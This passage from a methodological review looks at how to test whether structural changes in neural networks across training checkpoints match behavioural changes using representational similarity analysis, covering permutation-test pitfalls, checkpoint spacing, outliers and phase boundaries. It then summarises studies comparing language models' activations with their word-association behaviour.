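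Distances between successive snapshots can still share a trend. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear model whose steps shrank exponentially, and many training schedules reduce the step size. If weights and answers both change less as training goes on, their successive distances will correlate for that reason alone. The researcher can subtract a smooth trend from both sets of distances, but has to decide how smooth it should be. Noise also makes up a larger share of short distances when the network samples its answers. A relation that builds up over many snapshots may not show in single steps.

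In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) measured how language models changed from checkpoint to checkpoint during further training on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both. Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points, here the activations for a fixed set of prompts. It connects points within a certain distance of each other and records which clusters and loops appear and disappear as that distance grows. To measure changes in behaviour, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-word predictions of consecutive checkpoints.

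The timing comparison covered nine combinations of model and training data, with a checkpoint saved every five steps. Structure and behaviour changed fastest at the same checkpoint in four combinations, and structure peaked one checkpoint earlier in the other five. The main changes therefore happened at about the same time. But this comparison uses only the peak of each series, and both peaks came early, so it provides little evidence about whether larger structural changes generally go with larger behavioural ones.

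### Can relabelling respect time?

A *circular shift* moves every snapshot's answers along by the same number of places and returns those that pass the end to the beginning, so most of the order stays intact. This suits long recordings that fluctuate around a steady level. For example, Singh, Johnson-Yu and colleagues (2025) used circular shifts in *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives* to test whether the internal states of two simulated fish were related.

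Circular shifts fail for a drifting run because they make the first and last snapshots neighbours. The same reviewer of Schafer's study raised this objection to an earlier analysis. In the four-snapshot example, the three shifts give scores of 0.20, −0.31 and −0.14. All are far below the 0.857 that two unrelated walks would average without a shift, so the real order has an unfair advantage. With 100 snapshots from two unrelated walks, the real order would almost certainly score higher than all 99 shifts, giving a p-value of 0.01. With only 20 snapshots, there are just 20 positions, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.05.

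The even stricter requirement of preserving every lag allows only the original order and its exact reverse, however many snapshots there are. The p-value therefore cannot be lower than 1/2, even in the example, where the original order scores higher than the reverse. Relabelling the snapshots of a single run cannot give a useful test that preserves every lag.

Another approach is to generate artificial data with the same autocorrelation and use it in the permutation test in place of the relabelled data. Crabot and colleagues did this with Moran spectral randomisation, which splits a variable into patterns ranging from broad to fine. It then builds new variables in which each pattern accounts for the same share of the variance but the patterns combine differently. This corrected the false-positive rate in all their simulations, including those with irregularly spaced sites, where shifts are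 impossible. The simulations had at most ten variables measured at places on a map, so anyone using the method on checkpoints should first test it on simulated training runs.

Free shuffling can still be appropriate for a question about time. Malhotra and colleagues tested whether structural change was concentrated in the first third of training. They shuffled the checkpoints, recalculated the distances between consecutive ones, and compared the share that fell in the first third with the real share. The real share was significantly higher than the shuffled share in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data. Drift alone would not produce this result, because a random walk with equal steps has about a third of its movement in the first third, shuffled or not. The test supports an early burst of change, but it doesn't involve behaviour.

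### Relabelling whole training runs

The safest kind of relabelling leaves each run intact. Suppose a researcher trains five networks in the same way from different random seeds and saves checkpoints at the same steps. She can then pair the structural matrix of any run with the behavioural matrix of any other. If the scores come only from drift that all the runs share, mismatched pairs will score as high as matched ones. The number of runs limits the p-value, just as the number of snapshots does in the ordinary test, so five runs can give a significant result but three are too few.

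Malhotra and colleagues relabelled whole runs to test whether the three kinds of training data led to different structural changes. The test was impossible with one run for each kind, because their statistic added up the differences between all three runs and exchanging the labels did not change the total. They then trained three of the models with three seeds for each kind of data, giving nine runs per model. The p-values for the early part of training were 0.998, 0.92 and 0.93, so there was no evidence that the type of data mattered at that stage.

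They calculated that nine runs can be divided into three labelled groups in 1,680 ways, and gave 1/1,681 as the smallest possible p-value. However, the statistic doesn't depend on the names of the groups, so only 280 of these divisions are distinct and the smallest possible p-value is 1/280, or about 0.004. This doesn't affect their conclusion, but such high p-values suggest that the real groups were unusually similar to each other. That could happen if they used the same three seeds for every kind of data and the seed had a larger effect than the data. Exchanging labels only among runs with the same seed would then be a more sensitive test, with 36 distinct labellings and a smallest possible p-value of 0.028.

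Relabelling whole runs for RSA requires training several networks, and it detects only relations that differ between runs. Suppose every network reorganises its weights around step 3,000 and changes many of its answers at the same time. One run's structural matrix would then match any other run's behavioural matrix, so the test would find no relation, even if the reorganisation caused the new answers.

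## How much does the result depend on which snapshots are chosen?

Researchers usually save a network at only some training steps, and a different selection of snapshots from the same run can give a different RSA score. The score is most sensitive to the selection when there are too few snapshots, when one lies far from the rest, when their spacing doesn't match how quickly the network changes, or when they fall on both sides of an abrupt change.

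### Too few snapshots

One unusual snapshot among n affects 2/n of the pairwise distances, which is half with four snapshots, 20% with ten and 5% with 40.

To see how much the score depends on any one snapshot, a researcher can leave out each in turn and recalculate. The four snapshots in the worked example give:

| Snapshot left out | Remaining pairs | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| None | All six | 0.94 |
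| 1 | 2–3, 3–4, 2–4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3–4, 1–3, 1–4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1–2, 2–4, 1–4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 | 0.5 |

The two descriptions disagree only about whether 1–2 or 2–3 is the closer pair. Leaving out snapshot 1, 2 or 3 removes at least one of those pairs, and therefore the disagreement, while leaving out snapshot 4 keeps both. With three distances, ρ can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so even the smallest possible disagreement lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The lower ρ without snapshot 4 therefore doesn't show that snapshot 4 is special.

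The check is more useful with 20 snapshots, because leaving one out still keeps 171 of the 190 distances. If removing one snapshot changes the score a lot even then, that snapshot needs a closer look.

### One outlying snapshot

Suppose there are ten snapshots, and one is farther from the other nine than any of those nine are from each other, in both structure and behaviour. Otherwise the two descriptions are unrelated. The outlier's nine distances take the top ranks, 37 to 45, in both lists. Their average rank is 41, which is 18 above the overall average of 23. The other 36 distances have an average rank of 18.5, which is 4.5 below it. The order within each group is random, so only the difference between the groups contributes to the expected correlation:

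expected ρ = (9 × 18² + 36 × 4.5²) / 7,590 = 3,645 / 7,590 = 0.48

Here 7,590 is the sum of the squared differences between the ranks 1 to 45 and their average. More generally, if the same m of the N distances are the largest in both lists and everything else is random,

expected ρ = 3m(N − m) / (N² − 1)

| Snapshots | Distances involving the outlier | Expected ρ | Relabellings that match the outliers |
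|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 of 10 | 0.73 | 1 in 5 |
| 10 | 9 of 45 | 0.48 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 19 of 190 | 0.27 | 1 in 20 |
| 40 | 39 of 780 | 0.14 | 1 in 40 |

The permutation test gives little protection. With ten snapshots, only one relabelling in ten lines up the two outliers, and the others almost never score as high as the real data. The real score is equally likely to have any rank among the relabellings that line them up. The p-value therefore lies between 0 and about 0.10, and it falls below 0.05 about half the time. Adding snapshots lowers the score but makes a significant result more likely, and with 20 the p-value will usually be below 0.05.

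The outlier is usually an untrained first checkpoint. Its weights are random and its answers are meaningless, so it will tend to be far from the trained snapshots in both descriptions in every run. The resulting match is real, but it only shows that training changed the network. The test would be right if chance decided which snapshot was the outlier. Two unrelated descriptions would then share an outlier one time in ten, and half of those cases would be significant, which gives the usual 5% false positive rate.

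Leaving out one snapshot at a time makes a single outlier easy to spot. In the example with ten snapshots, leaving out the outlier lowers the expected score from 0.48 to 0, while leaving out any other snapshot raises it to 0.52. If a score depends on the untrained network in this way, the researcher should report it with and without that snapshot.

### Uneven spacing

Researchers usually space snapshots either linearly, with the same number of training steps between them, or logarithmically, multiplying the step number by the same factor each time. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) used a logarithmic schedule for Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 published checkpoints for each size. It used the untrained model and 29 steps between 1 and 143,000. About three quarters of the snapshots in such a schedule fall within the first 10,000 steps,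 or 7% of training. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) also used logarithmic spacing, to capture both early and late training.

What matters for RSA is how far the network moves between snapshots, which neither schedule controls. Consider five snapshots between steps 1,000 and 16,000:

| Schedule | Network moves at a steady rate | Network moves equally far each time the step number doubles |
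|---|---|---|
| Linear: 1,000, 4,750, 8,500, 12,250, 16,000 | No outlier | First snapshot is an outlier |
| Logarithmic: 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 | Last snapshot is an outlier | No outlier |

On the logarithmic schedule, the last snapshot is at least 8,000 steps from every other, while the first four are at most 7,000 steps apart. If the network drifts steadily, the four largest distances all involve the last snapshot. This is a special case of lag acting as a shared cause, in which much of the effect comes from one snapshot. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) used a schedule with a similar property, evaluating networks after 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 training steps. The last snapshot is at least 5,000 steps from every other, and the others are at most 5,000 steps apart.

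Some experiments have natural points at which to take snapshots. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), networks learned one task after another, with one checkpoint per task, 20 for one network and 18 for another. The study grouped the similarities between checkpoints by the number of tasks between them. Training steps matter less in such a design, but a difficult task may still change the network more than an easy one.

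The spacing between checkpoints can change some results but not others. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) looked for the five directions of change that mattered most to a small network's behaviour, first with a checkpoint every 100 steps and then with wider gaps. The overlap with the directions found at 100 steps, where 1 means that both sets span the same space, was 0.850 with checkpoints 200 steps apart, 0.743 at 500 steps and 0.527 at 1,000. Five directions still fitted the run almost perfectly at the widest spacing, but they spanned a partly different space.

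*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) found a more stable result. It measured how winding a network's path through training was on four versions of a task, from simple to complex. Keeping only every 20th checkpoint skips some of the bends, so the paths looked straighter. The average measurement fell from 1.26 to 1.09 for the simplest version and from 2.05 to 1.71 for the most complex. The order of the four versions stayed the same at every checkpoint spacing.

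A researcher can check how much an RSA score depends on the choice of snapshots by recalculating it with every second, fifth and tenth snapshot, and then comparing evenly spaced snapshots with the same number of logarithmically spaced ones. These last two selections can give different scores without either being wrong, because logarithmically spaced snapshots mostly cover early training, evenly spaced ones mostly cover the rest, and structure may match behaviour in only one of those periods.

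### What wide gaps can hide

In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) analysed enough checkpoints of two open language models to show what a sparser selection would miss. They used 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B, taking every third of OLMo's 558 published checkpoints.

They studied the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input and output. At every checkpoint they measured the distances between words and used Kendall's τ to compare them with outside information about meaning and grammar. For meaning, they used sources such as people's ratings of how similar two words are. For grammar, they built matrices that gave two words a distance of 0 if they belonged to the same class, such as verbs, and 1 otherwise. Because the items were words, this was the input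 design repeated at each checkpoint.

In Pythia, the match with meaning came close to its final level within about 10,000 steps. The match with most of the grammatical classifications peaked at around 15% of training and then settled at a lower level. The embeddings kept changing well after step 20,000. They gradually came to reflect how common each word is, and the largest late changes brought rare technical nouns closer to their plurals.

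Ten snapshots spread evenly over Pythia's 143,000 training steps would be almost 16,000 steps apart. Nearly all of the improvement in the match with meaning would happen between the first two, and the other eight intervals would mainly show slower changes. A logarithmic schedule would show the early improvement in detail, but only about a sixth of its snapshots would come after step 20,000.

The result also depends on which words are used for the measurement. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency. By the end of training, the arrangement of the top 100 had no correlation with their random starting arrangement, while most of the less common groups kept some trace of theirs. An untrained checkpoint would therefore stand out more in a structural matrix based on very common words than in one based on rarer words.

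OLMo gave similar results except on parts of speech, where its match kept rising after the early jump instead of falling back. The 339 checkpoints cover two training runs in great detail, but that gives only two cases, with conflicting results, for judging whether the match with parts of speech usually peaks early.

### Abrupt changes

An abrupt change splits the snapshots into two groups. Suppose five of ten snapshots come before the change and five after it, and in both descriptions every distance between the groups is larger than every distance within them. There are 25 distances between the groups and 20 within them, so the expected score is 3 × 25 × 20 / 2,024, or 0.74, even if the two descriptions agree on nothing else. Only one relabelling in 126 keeps the groups intact, so the p-value will usually be below 0.01.

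That p-value exaggerates the evidence, which is only that structure and behaviour both jumped between the same two snapshots. There are nine gaps between successive snapshots, so if each jump were equally likely to fall into any of them, the two would coincide by chance one time in nine. The permutation test gives a much smaller figure because it includes arrangements that a single jump can't produce, such as snapshots 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 forming one group.

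Leaving out one snapshot doesn't reveal the problem, because the others in its group remain. With four snapshots on one side and five on the other, the expected score is still 0.74. The same thing can happen at the start of a logarithmic schedule, where the snapshots at steps 0, 1, 2 and 4 may all be practically untrained, so removing one still leaves three.

A better check is to analyse each phase separately. If only the jump connects the two descriptions, the expected score within each phase is zero. Each phase needs enough snapshots, because with only five, the p-value can't be below 0.008.

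The researcher also has to decide where one phase ends and the next begins. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, show how to do this without adjusting the boundary to fit the result. They had 500 checkpoints, saved every 100 epochs (passes through the training data), from one run of a small network learning to add numbers modulo 113. The network does this by combining waves of five main frequencies. For each frequency, they measured how strongly part of the network distorts small circles into ellipses, with 0 meaning no distortion.

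The typical distortion fell from 0.939 in the untrained network to 0.492 at epoch 200. By epoch 1,400 it was 0.391, about the same as at epoch 40,000. The mechanism that does the addition formed much later. The five frequencies explained 3% of the variation in the network's outputs at epoch 2,400 and 97% at epoch 40,000, with most of the rise between epochs 5,400 and 11,400. Five snapshots spread evenly over the run would be about 12,500 epochs apart, so both changes would fall between the first two and look simultaneous.

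Fuentes and colleagues used the network's error curves to set the boundaries before they looked at the distortion. They tested whether at least 60% of the change in distortion came before epoch 2,390, when the network began to do better on new problems, and all five frequencies passed. As a check, they had also chosen an earlier cut-off at epoch 500, which four of the five passed. One frequency's result means little at either cut-off, because its distortion was only 0.0035 lower at epoch 40,000 than at the start. Without it, all four remaining frequencies pass at epoch 2,390 and three of the four pass at epoch 500.

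Developers sometimes create the boundary themselves by changing how they train a model. In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) compared the shape of word representations across checkpoints of OLMo 2. They took 15 checkpoints from the main part of training and 15 from a final stage, when the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, falls steadily to zero. During the main part, the representations followed a general trend but were inconsistent from one checkpoint to another. In the final stage, they differed at first and then converged as the learning rate fell.

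An RSA on all 30 checkpoints together would mix these two patterns. OLMo's developers also ran the final stage three times and averaged the resulting models. The last 15 checkpoints therefore come from three separate branches, five from each, and don't form a single sequence in time.

Splitting a run into phases and analysing them separately leaves out the jump between them, which may be where any connection between structure and behaviour is clearest. Several training runs can provide a better test. If the jump comes at different times in different runs, the researcher can check whether runs whose structure jumps later also have a later jump in behaviour.

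### Redrawing the snapshots

A researcher can draw many random sets of snapshots and see how much the score varies, rather than rely on one schedule. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, using small language models trained on Brocanto2, an artificial language that 102 adults were also learning. The GPT-P model learned to predict the next word, GPT-F to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and GPT-PF to do both. The researchers wanted to know whether changes inside a model accompany changes in its performance.

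They used 288 phrases and sentences as items and proceeded as follows:

1. Draw 12 checkpoints at random from those before the model's best one.
2. For each of the 66 pairs of checkpoints, subtract every item's activations at the earlier checkpoint from its activations at the later one.
3. Measure how far apart the items are in these changes, which gives one matrix.
4. Build a second matrix from the changes in performance on each item. For GPT-P this was the change in the probability it gave the sentence, and for GPT-F the change in its judgement.
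5. Calculate Spearman's ρ between the two matrices, and average it over the 66 pairs.
6. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.

A positive score means that items whose representations changed in similar ways also changed similarly in performance. Every entry in a pair of matrices covers the same stretch of training, so lag can't create a match, as it can when the items are snapshots. A property of the items, such as their length, could still create one.

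The association was positive in all three models. It was weaker in GPT-P than in GPT-F, where it was strongest in the two hidden layers. In GPT-PF, changes in the representations were associated with changes in both kinds of performance, more strongly in later layers. Yang and colleagues used only checkpoints from before each model's best one, so these results cover the period of improvement and don't show whether the association continues once performance levels off.

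For other analyses, the researchers chose four checkpoints per model, spaced by performance. The GPT-P checkpoints had accuracies of 0.33, 0.52, 0.71 and 0.91, and the GPT-F checkpoints had 0.51, 0.67, 0.83 and 1.00. Readers can then compare the two models at similar stages of improvement, even if one learns faster. These checkpoints would be a poor choice for an RSA that uses accuracy gaps as behavioural distances, because their spacing fixes those gaps in advance.

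Which model matched people better depended on the checkpoint. Yang and colleagues compared the models' representations with people's judgements of the same sentences. In the first hidden layer, GPT-P matched people better at the first two checkpoints, there was no reliable difference at the third, and GPT-F was clearly better at the fourth. Testing only the fully trained models would have missed GPT-P's early advantage.

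### Why redrawn sets are not replications

Results from a thousand redrawn sets of checkpoints are not independent of one another. If 60 checkpoints are available, two random sets of 12 will share 2.4 checkpoints on average. Even two sets with none in common come from the same training run, with the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order.

If the 1,000 scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, treating them as independent would give their average a standard error of 0.0016. Drawing 100,000 sets would reduce that to 0.00016, even though no more networks had been trained. The spread of the scores still shows how much the result depends on which checkpoints are chosen from this run, but new runs are needed to measure how much it varies from one run to another.

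Yang and colleagues' results show how large that second kind of variation can be. They trained GPT-P and GPT-F ten times each from different random starting weights and compared every network with scans of the learners' brains. Each model arranged the sentences internally in fairly similar ways from run to run, with average correlations of about 0.71 for GPT-P and 0.77 for GPT-F. But GPT-P matched brain activity significantly in all ten runs, while GPT-F did so in only four. If they had trained GPT-F only once, their conclusion about it would have depended on the random seed, and redrawing checkpoints from that run could not have revealed this.

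In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) also describe their checkpoints as "structured repeated measurements". They simplified the activations in one layer at a time and measured how much this changed a model's predictions. Using different methods, they took 5,376 measurements across seven language models, with eight checkpoints and six layers per model, but each model had only one training run. They report medians and ranges instead of testing the individual measurements for significance.

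Their results support that caution. Simplifying the activations did more damage at later checkpoints in three Pythia models (correlations between 0.83 and 1.00) but less in EuroBERT-210M (between −0.79 and −0.62). More Pythia checkpoints would have made the Pythia trend more precise, but they would not have revealed the opposite trend in EuroBERT.

### Fixing the rule in advance

A researcher can space the snapshots linearly or logarithmically, keep or drop the untrained network, and use the whole run or one phase, which makes eight possible analyses. As with the choice of distance measure, it is safer to name one main analysis before calculating any scores and to report the others as checks. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* does this for one of its comparisons, naming the result at 50,000 training steps as the primary one.

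Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, went further and fixed a complete selection rule before training the networks that would test it. The networks learned to add numbers modulo 97. Truong developed the method on five pairs of runs and then trained ten new pairs. The two runs in a pair had the same starting weights and saw the same examples in the same order. They differed only in weight decay, a pressure during training that shrinks the weights. The rule was:

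1. Every 100 steps, record the network's loss (its error), its accuracy and the overall size of its weights.
2. Keep only the points before the run first reaches 95% accuracy on new problems.
3. Discard points where the size of the weights is still within 5% of its starting value.
4. Sort the remaining points into nine cells, by low, medium or high weight size and low, medium or high training loss.
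5. From each run, take the point closest to the centre of each cell.
6. Use a cell only if at least three pairs of runs supply a point for it at each level of weight decay.

Truong then retrained the runs exactly as before and saved them only at the selected points. Six cells met the last condition, which left 114 snapshots.

The rule deals with several of the problems above. It removes the nearly untrained snapshots and stops before the network has fully mastered the task. It also spaces snapshots by the state of the network instead of by step number, so snapshots from fast and slow runs are comparable. The rule does not depend on the outcome Truong wanted to measure.

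The exact wording of the selection rule mattered because some runs dropped back below 95% accuracy long after first passing it. A rule that kept every point below 95% would have included these late points, a difference of 47 recorded points.

To measure how each network responded to a disturbance, Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and compared the network's error with that of an undisturbed copy 500 steps after the snapshot. Truong did this three times for each snapshot, with different random batches of examples. Once differences between runs were removed, 93% of the remaining variance came from differences between snapshots and 7% from differences between repetitions. After 2,000 steps, the snapshots' share had fallen to 53%. To calculate the uncertainty, Truong counted each pair of runs as one independent case, so the 114 snapshots amounted to ten cases.

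Truong also tested whether 15 measures of a network's weights, activations and training state could predict its response. Within a run, the measures helped predict which snapshots would respond more strongly than that run's average, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46. A harder test was to match each snapshot with one from a different run that would respond the same way. Adding the 15 measures to weight size and loss improved these matches by 16%. But Truong then took the part of the measures that weight size and loss could not predict and shuffled it between runs. In 30% of these shuffles, the matches were at least as good.

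These last two results are less secure than the first, because they are partly based on the five pairs of runs that Truong used to develop the method. They still give a reason not to mix comparisons within a run with comparisons between runs, since a structural measure that tracks behaviour within one run may not track it across runs. A researcher should therefore decide in advance which kind of comparison the dissimilarity matrix will contain.

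## How well do structure and behaviour match in trained networks?

Researchers can compare a network's activations with its own answers. The largest study of this kind found a moderate match that depended heavily on the behavioural task. Researchers can also test whether networks that differ more internally behave more differently. These results are harder to interpret, because differences in training data can affect both internal structure and behaviour.

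### Eight language models and their own answers

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. The items were the same 5,000 common English nouns for every model, so the study repeats the input design in each model.

The behaviour came from two tasks that psychologists use with people. In *forced choice*, the model received a cue word and a list of up to 16 other nouns, and had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. The researchers split the other 4,999 nouns into 313 lists for each cue, so every noun was a candidate once. In *free association*, the model received only the cue and had to produce five associated words. The researchers repeated this 126 times per cue, with random sampling.

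That makes a total of 439 trials per cue in each model, or about 17.6 million trials across 5,000 cues and eight models. The two tasks yielded almost the same amount of data, 626 and 630 words per cue. Some forced-choice answers were invalid, for example because they named a word that wasn't on the list. Asking again raised the share of valid answers from 85% to 96%.

Two nouns counted as similar in behaviour if they led to similar responses. "Dog" and "cat" would be similar because the model picks "leash" or "pet" for both, whether or not it ever picks "cat" for "dog". Some responses are common for almost any cue, so the researchers first gave each response j to a cue i the weight

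max(0, log [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))])

Here P(i, j) is the share of all responses that pair cue i with response j, and P(i) and P(j) are the overall shares of the cue and the response. A word that the model gives for every cue gets a weight near zero. The similarity of two nouns is the cosine between their lists of weights.

For the structural description, the researchers recorded each noun's activations at every layer in four ways. They averaged over 50 ordinary web sentences containing the noun, asked the model what the noun means, and inserted the noun into the instructions for each of the two tasks. They then calculated Pearson's r between the activation similarities and the behavioural ones for a random sample of 500,000 of the 12.5 million pairs of nouns. Using similarities instead of distances does not affect the score, because converting to distances (one minus the cosine) reverses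 both lists.

For comparison, they replaced the behaviour with three other sources of word similarity. FastText is an older system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the text around it. BERT is an early language model. The third source was the average similarity of two nouns in the activations of the other seven models. The scores, averaged over models and layers, were:

| Compared with the model's activations | All four methods | Web sentences | Other three methods |
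|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' activations | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.80 |
| Its own forced choices | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Its own free associations | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Forced choice matched the activations more than twice as well as free association did, and its advantage held in all eight models. Free association did no better than FastText, which uses no information about the model being tested.

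Behaviour on a task did not match the activations any better when the researcher recorded them during that same task. Forced choice scored 0.46 with either set of task instructions, and free association scored 0.20 with either.

The recording method mattered more for where the match was best. When the prompt focused on the noun, forced choice matched best about 30% of the way through the network, compared with about 72% for web sentences. Averaging over many sentences mixes a word's different senses and topics, which probably weakens the match in the earlier layers, where web sentences scored 0.31 on average and the other methods 0.47. The average curve for web sentences peaks at layer 42, but only Gemma 2 has that many layers, so the relative depth is more informative. Similarity-measure benchmarks such as ReSi mainly use the last hidden layer, according to *From Layers to Networks* (2026),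 and would miss an early peak.

The scores also varied widely between models and words. Gemma 2 had the highest average, 0.55, with the forced-choice instructions, and Qwen2.5 had the lowest, 0.08, with web sentences. Scores rose from 0.37 for the least common third of the nouns to 0.47 for the most common third.

### Why forced choice reveals more

Each cue in the free association task received 630 responses, but these contained only about 22 different words on average. Two unrelated nouns therefore often have no response in common, so their similarity is exactly zero. The data can show that "dog" is close to "cat", but not whether it is closer to "bridge" or to "treaty".

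In forced choice, each candidate word appears once per cue, so the model's 626 choices for a cue are all different words. Two cues would share about 78 of these words even if the choices were random. The model also has to choose two words when nothing on the list is closely related to the cue, which reveals weak relations that would never come up in free association.

The nearest neighbours support this explanation. Schiekiera and colleagues checked how many of each noun's five closest neighbours in the activations were also among its five closest in behaviour. The share was 20% for forced choice and 18% for free association, compared with 0.1% by chance, so free association finds the closest words almost as well as forced choice. With the 200 closest neighbours, the share rose to 29% for forced choice, but for free association it was highest with five. RSA mostly measures agreement about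 more distant words, because only a tiny fraction of the 12.5 million pairs are close neighbours.

The effect of compressing the data supports the same conclusion. Compression merges responses that tend to occur together, so two cues can count as similar without sharing an exact word. It raised the scores for free association and hardly changed those for forced choice.

Forced choice had the largest advantage over free association for abstract nouns. It scored 0.32 higher for words about thinking and 0.29 higher for words about feelings, but only 0.10 higher for foods. For words about quantity, both tasks scored about 0.50.

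However, the tasks differ in more than the number of permitted answers. In the forced-choice task, the models were told explicitly to pick similar or related words, and they usually answered without random sampling. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences. Forced choice also has its own source of noise, because whether the model picks "leash" for "dog" depends on the other words on the list.

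A researcher could instead ask a model directly how similar two items are. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) did this with six language models and every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* Asking about every pair of 5,000 nouns would take at least 12.5 million questions per model, eight times as many as forced choice requires.

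The ratings depended on how close two numbers were in value and how many digits they shared, which together explained 73% of the variance on average. The researchers also trained *probes*, weighted sums of a layer's activations, to predict each kind of distance inside one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found both kinds there. This is another comparison within one system, but it is looser than RSA because a probe can pick out whatever part of the activations predicts its target, while RSA uses the distances between the activations as they are.

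### How much of the match is specific to each model?

Other models' activations predicted a model's activations much better than its own forced choices did. The scores were 0.74 and 0.43, which when squared give 55% and 18% of the variance. The comparison somewhat favours the other models, because it uses activations to predict activations and averaging over seven models reduces noise. Still, it shows that much of how a model arranges nouns is common to all the models. A match between a model's choices and its activations could therefore come largely from this shared arrangement.

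Schiekiera and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour helps predict the similarities between its activations for held-out nouns, beyond what FastText, BERT and the other models' activations already predict. They fitted a regression on pairs drawn from 4,000 nouns and tested it on all 499,500 pairs of the remaining 1,000. Without behaviour, the regression explained 56.9% of the variance on average. Adding forced choice raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free association instead raised it by 0.2. Adding both gave 58.7%, slightly less than adding only forced choice, which can happen because an extra predictor sometimes worsens predictions for new words.

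Forced choice produced a gain in every model, but the size of the gain depended on subtracting the average activations before computing similarities. Without that step, forced choice added only 0.4 points.

Even the 2.2 points may not all be specific to the model. The other models' similarities were averaged over all their layers, which could hide structure that every model has at a particular depth. Forced choice might produce some of that structure.

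The choices differ between models. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a noun's pattern of similarities to 1,000 other nouns. It was right 99.96% of the time for forced choice and 58.7% for free association, compared with 12.5% for guessing in either task. But the classifier could be identifying models by habits that have little to do with how their activations arrange nouns, such as favouring certain words whenever they appear on a list.

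A more direct test would compare each model's choices with the activations of all eight models. If a model's choices matched the other models' activations as well as its own, the 0.43 would reflect only the shared arrangement. There are 40,320 ways to pair eight sets of choices with eight sets of activations, enough for a permutation test.

### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

Scores can be much higher when the items have a natural order. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They grouped the questions by answer and, within each group, averaged the layer 28 activations and the probabilities the model gave each possible answer. Each item was therefore an answer, such as a day of the week, and both descriptions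 of it came from the same model.

The researchers fitted a smooth curve through the activations and another through the output probabilities. They measured distances between outputs along the second curve. For the activations, they tried both straight lines and distances along the first curve:

| Items | Straight lines between activations | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.89 | 0.99 |
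| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 |

Measuring distance along the curve is useful when the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter. The outputs for "b" and "d" then hardly overlap, and neither do those for "b" and "w", so in a straight line both pairs are about as far apart as two outputs can be. Along the curve, "w" is much farther from "b" than "d" is.

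However, measuring distance along the curve also makes high scores easier to get. The distance from "b" to "e" is the sum of the three steps between them. If the letters are in alphabetical order and roughly evenly spaced on both curves, both distances are roughly proportional to the number of steps and will correlate at nearly 1. Position in the alphabet then has the same effect as lag in a series of snapshots. The scores of 0.999 show that the activations and the outputs both keep the letters in order, but they are little evidence of any finer agreement. Straight-line distances are a harder test, and their scores for ages and months are much lower.

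### Networks trained on successive periods

Yang and colleagues, who redrew 12 checkpoints at a time, found that changes inside a model accompanied changes in its performance during a single training run. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, also studied change over time, but by comparing separate systems, each a network trained from scratch on data from a different period.

Guan used two datasets. Fakeddit contains Reddit posts in six categories, such as true content, satire and manipulated content, and Guan divided it into 35 windows of 60 days. The other contains Yelp reviews with one to five stars, which Guan divided into 56 windows of 90 days. For each window, Guan trained ten small networks from different random seeds and tested them on all the other windows.

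To compare the weights, Guan first reordered the hidden units so that units with similar connections lined up. Principal component analysis then reduced each network's weights to three numbers, which kept only about 11% of the variance. A hidden Markov model, which finds stretches of a sequence where the measurements stay similar, grouped the windows into successive periods. These periods, 11 for Fakeddit and 15 for Yelp, were the items.

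Guan measured the structural distance between two periods as the distance between the average weights of the networks trained in each. The behavioural measure was how well networks trained in one period classified data from the other. Guan subtracted the average score for each test window because some windows are harder than others. The rank correlation between distance and performance was −0.617 for Fakeddit and −0.285 for Yelp.

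The sign is negative because the behavioural measure is a performance score, not a distance, and networks whose weights were farther apart did worse on each other's data. If Guan had measured how much performance fell, the same results would have been 0.617 and 0.285, so they correspond to positive RSA scores. Unlike in ordinary RSA, the behavioural table is not symmetrical, because a network trained on 2013 data may do better on 2018 data than a network trained on 2018 data does on 2013 data. Guan kept both directions, so each structural distance appears twice.

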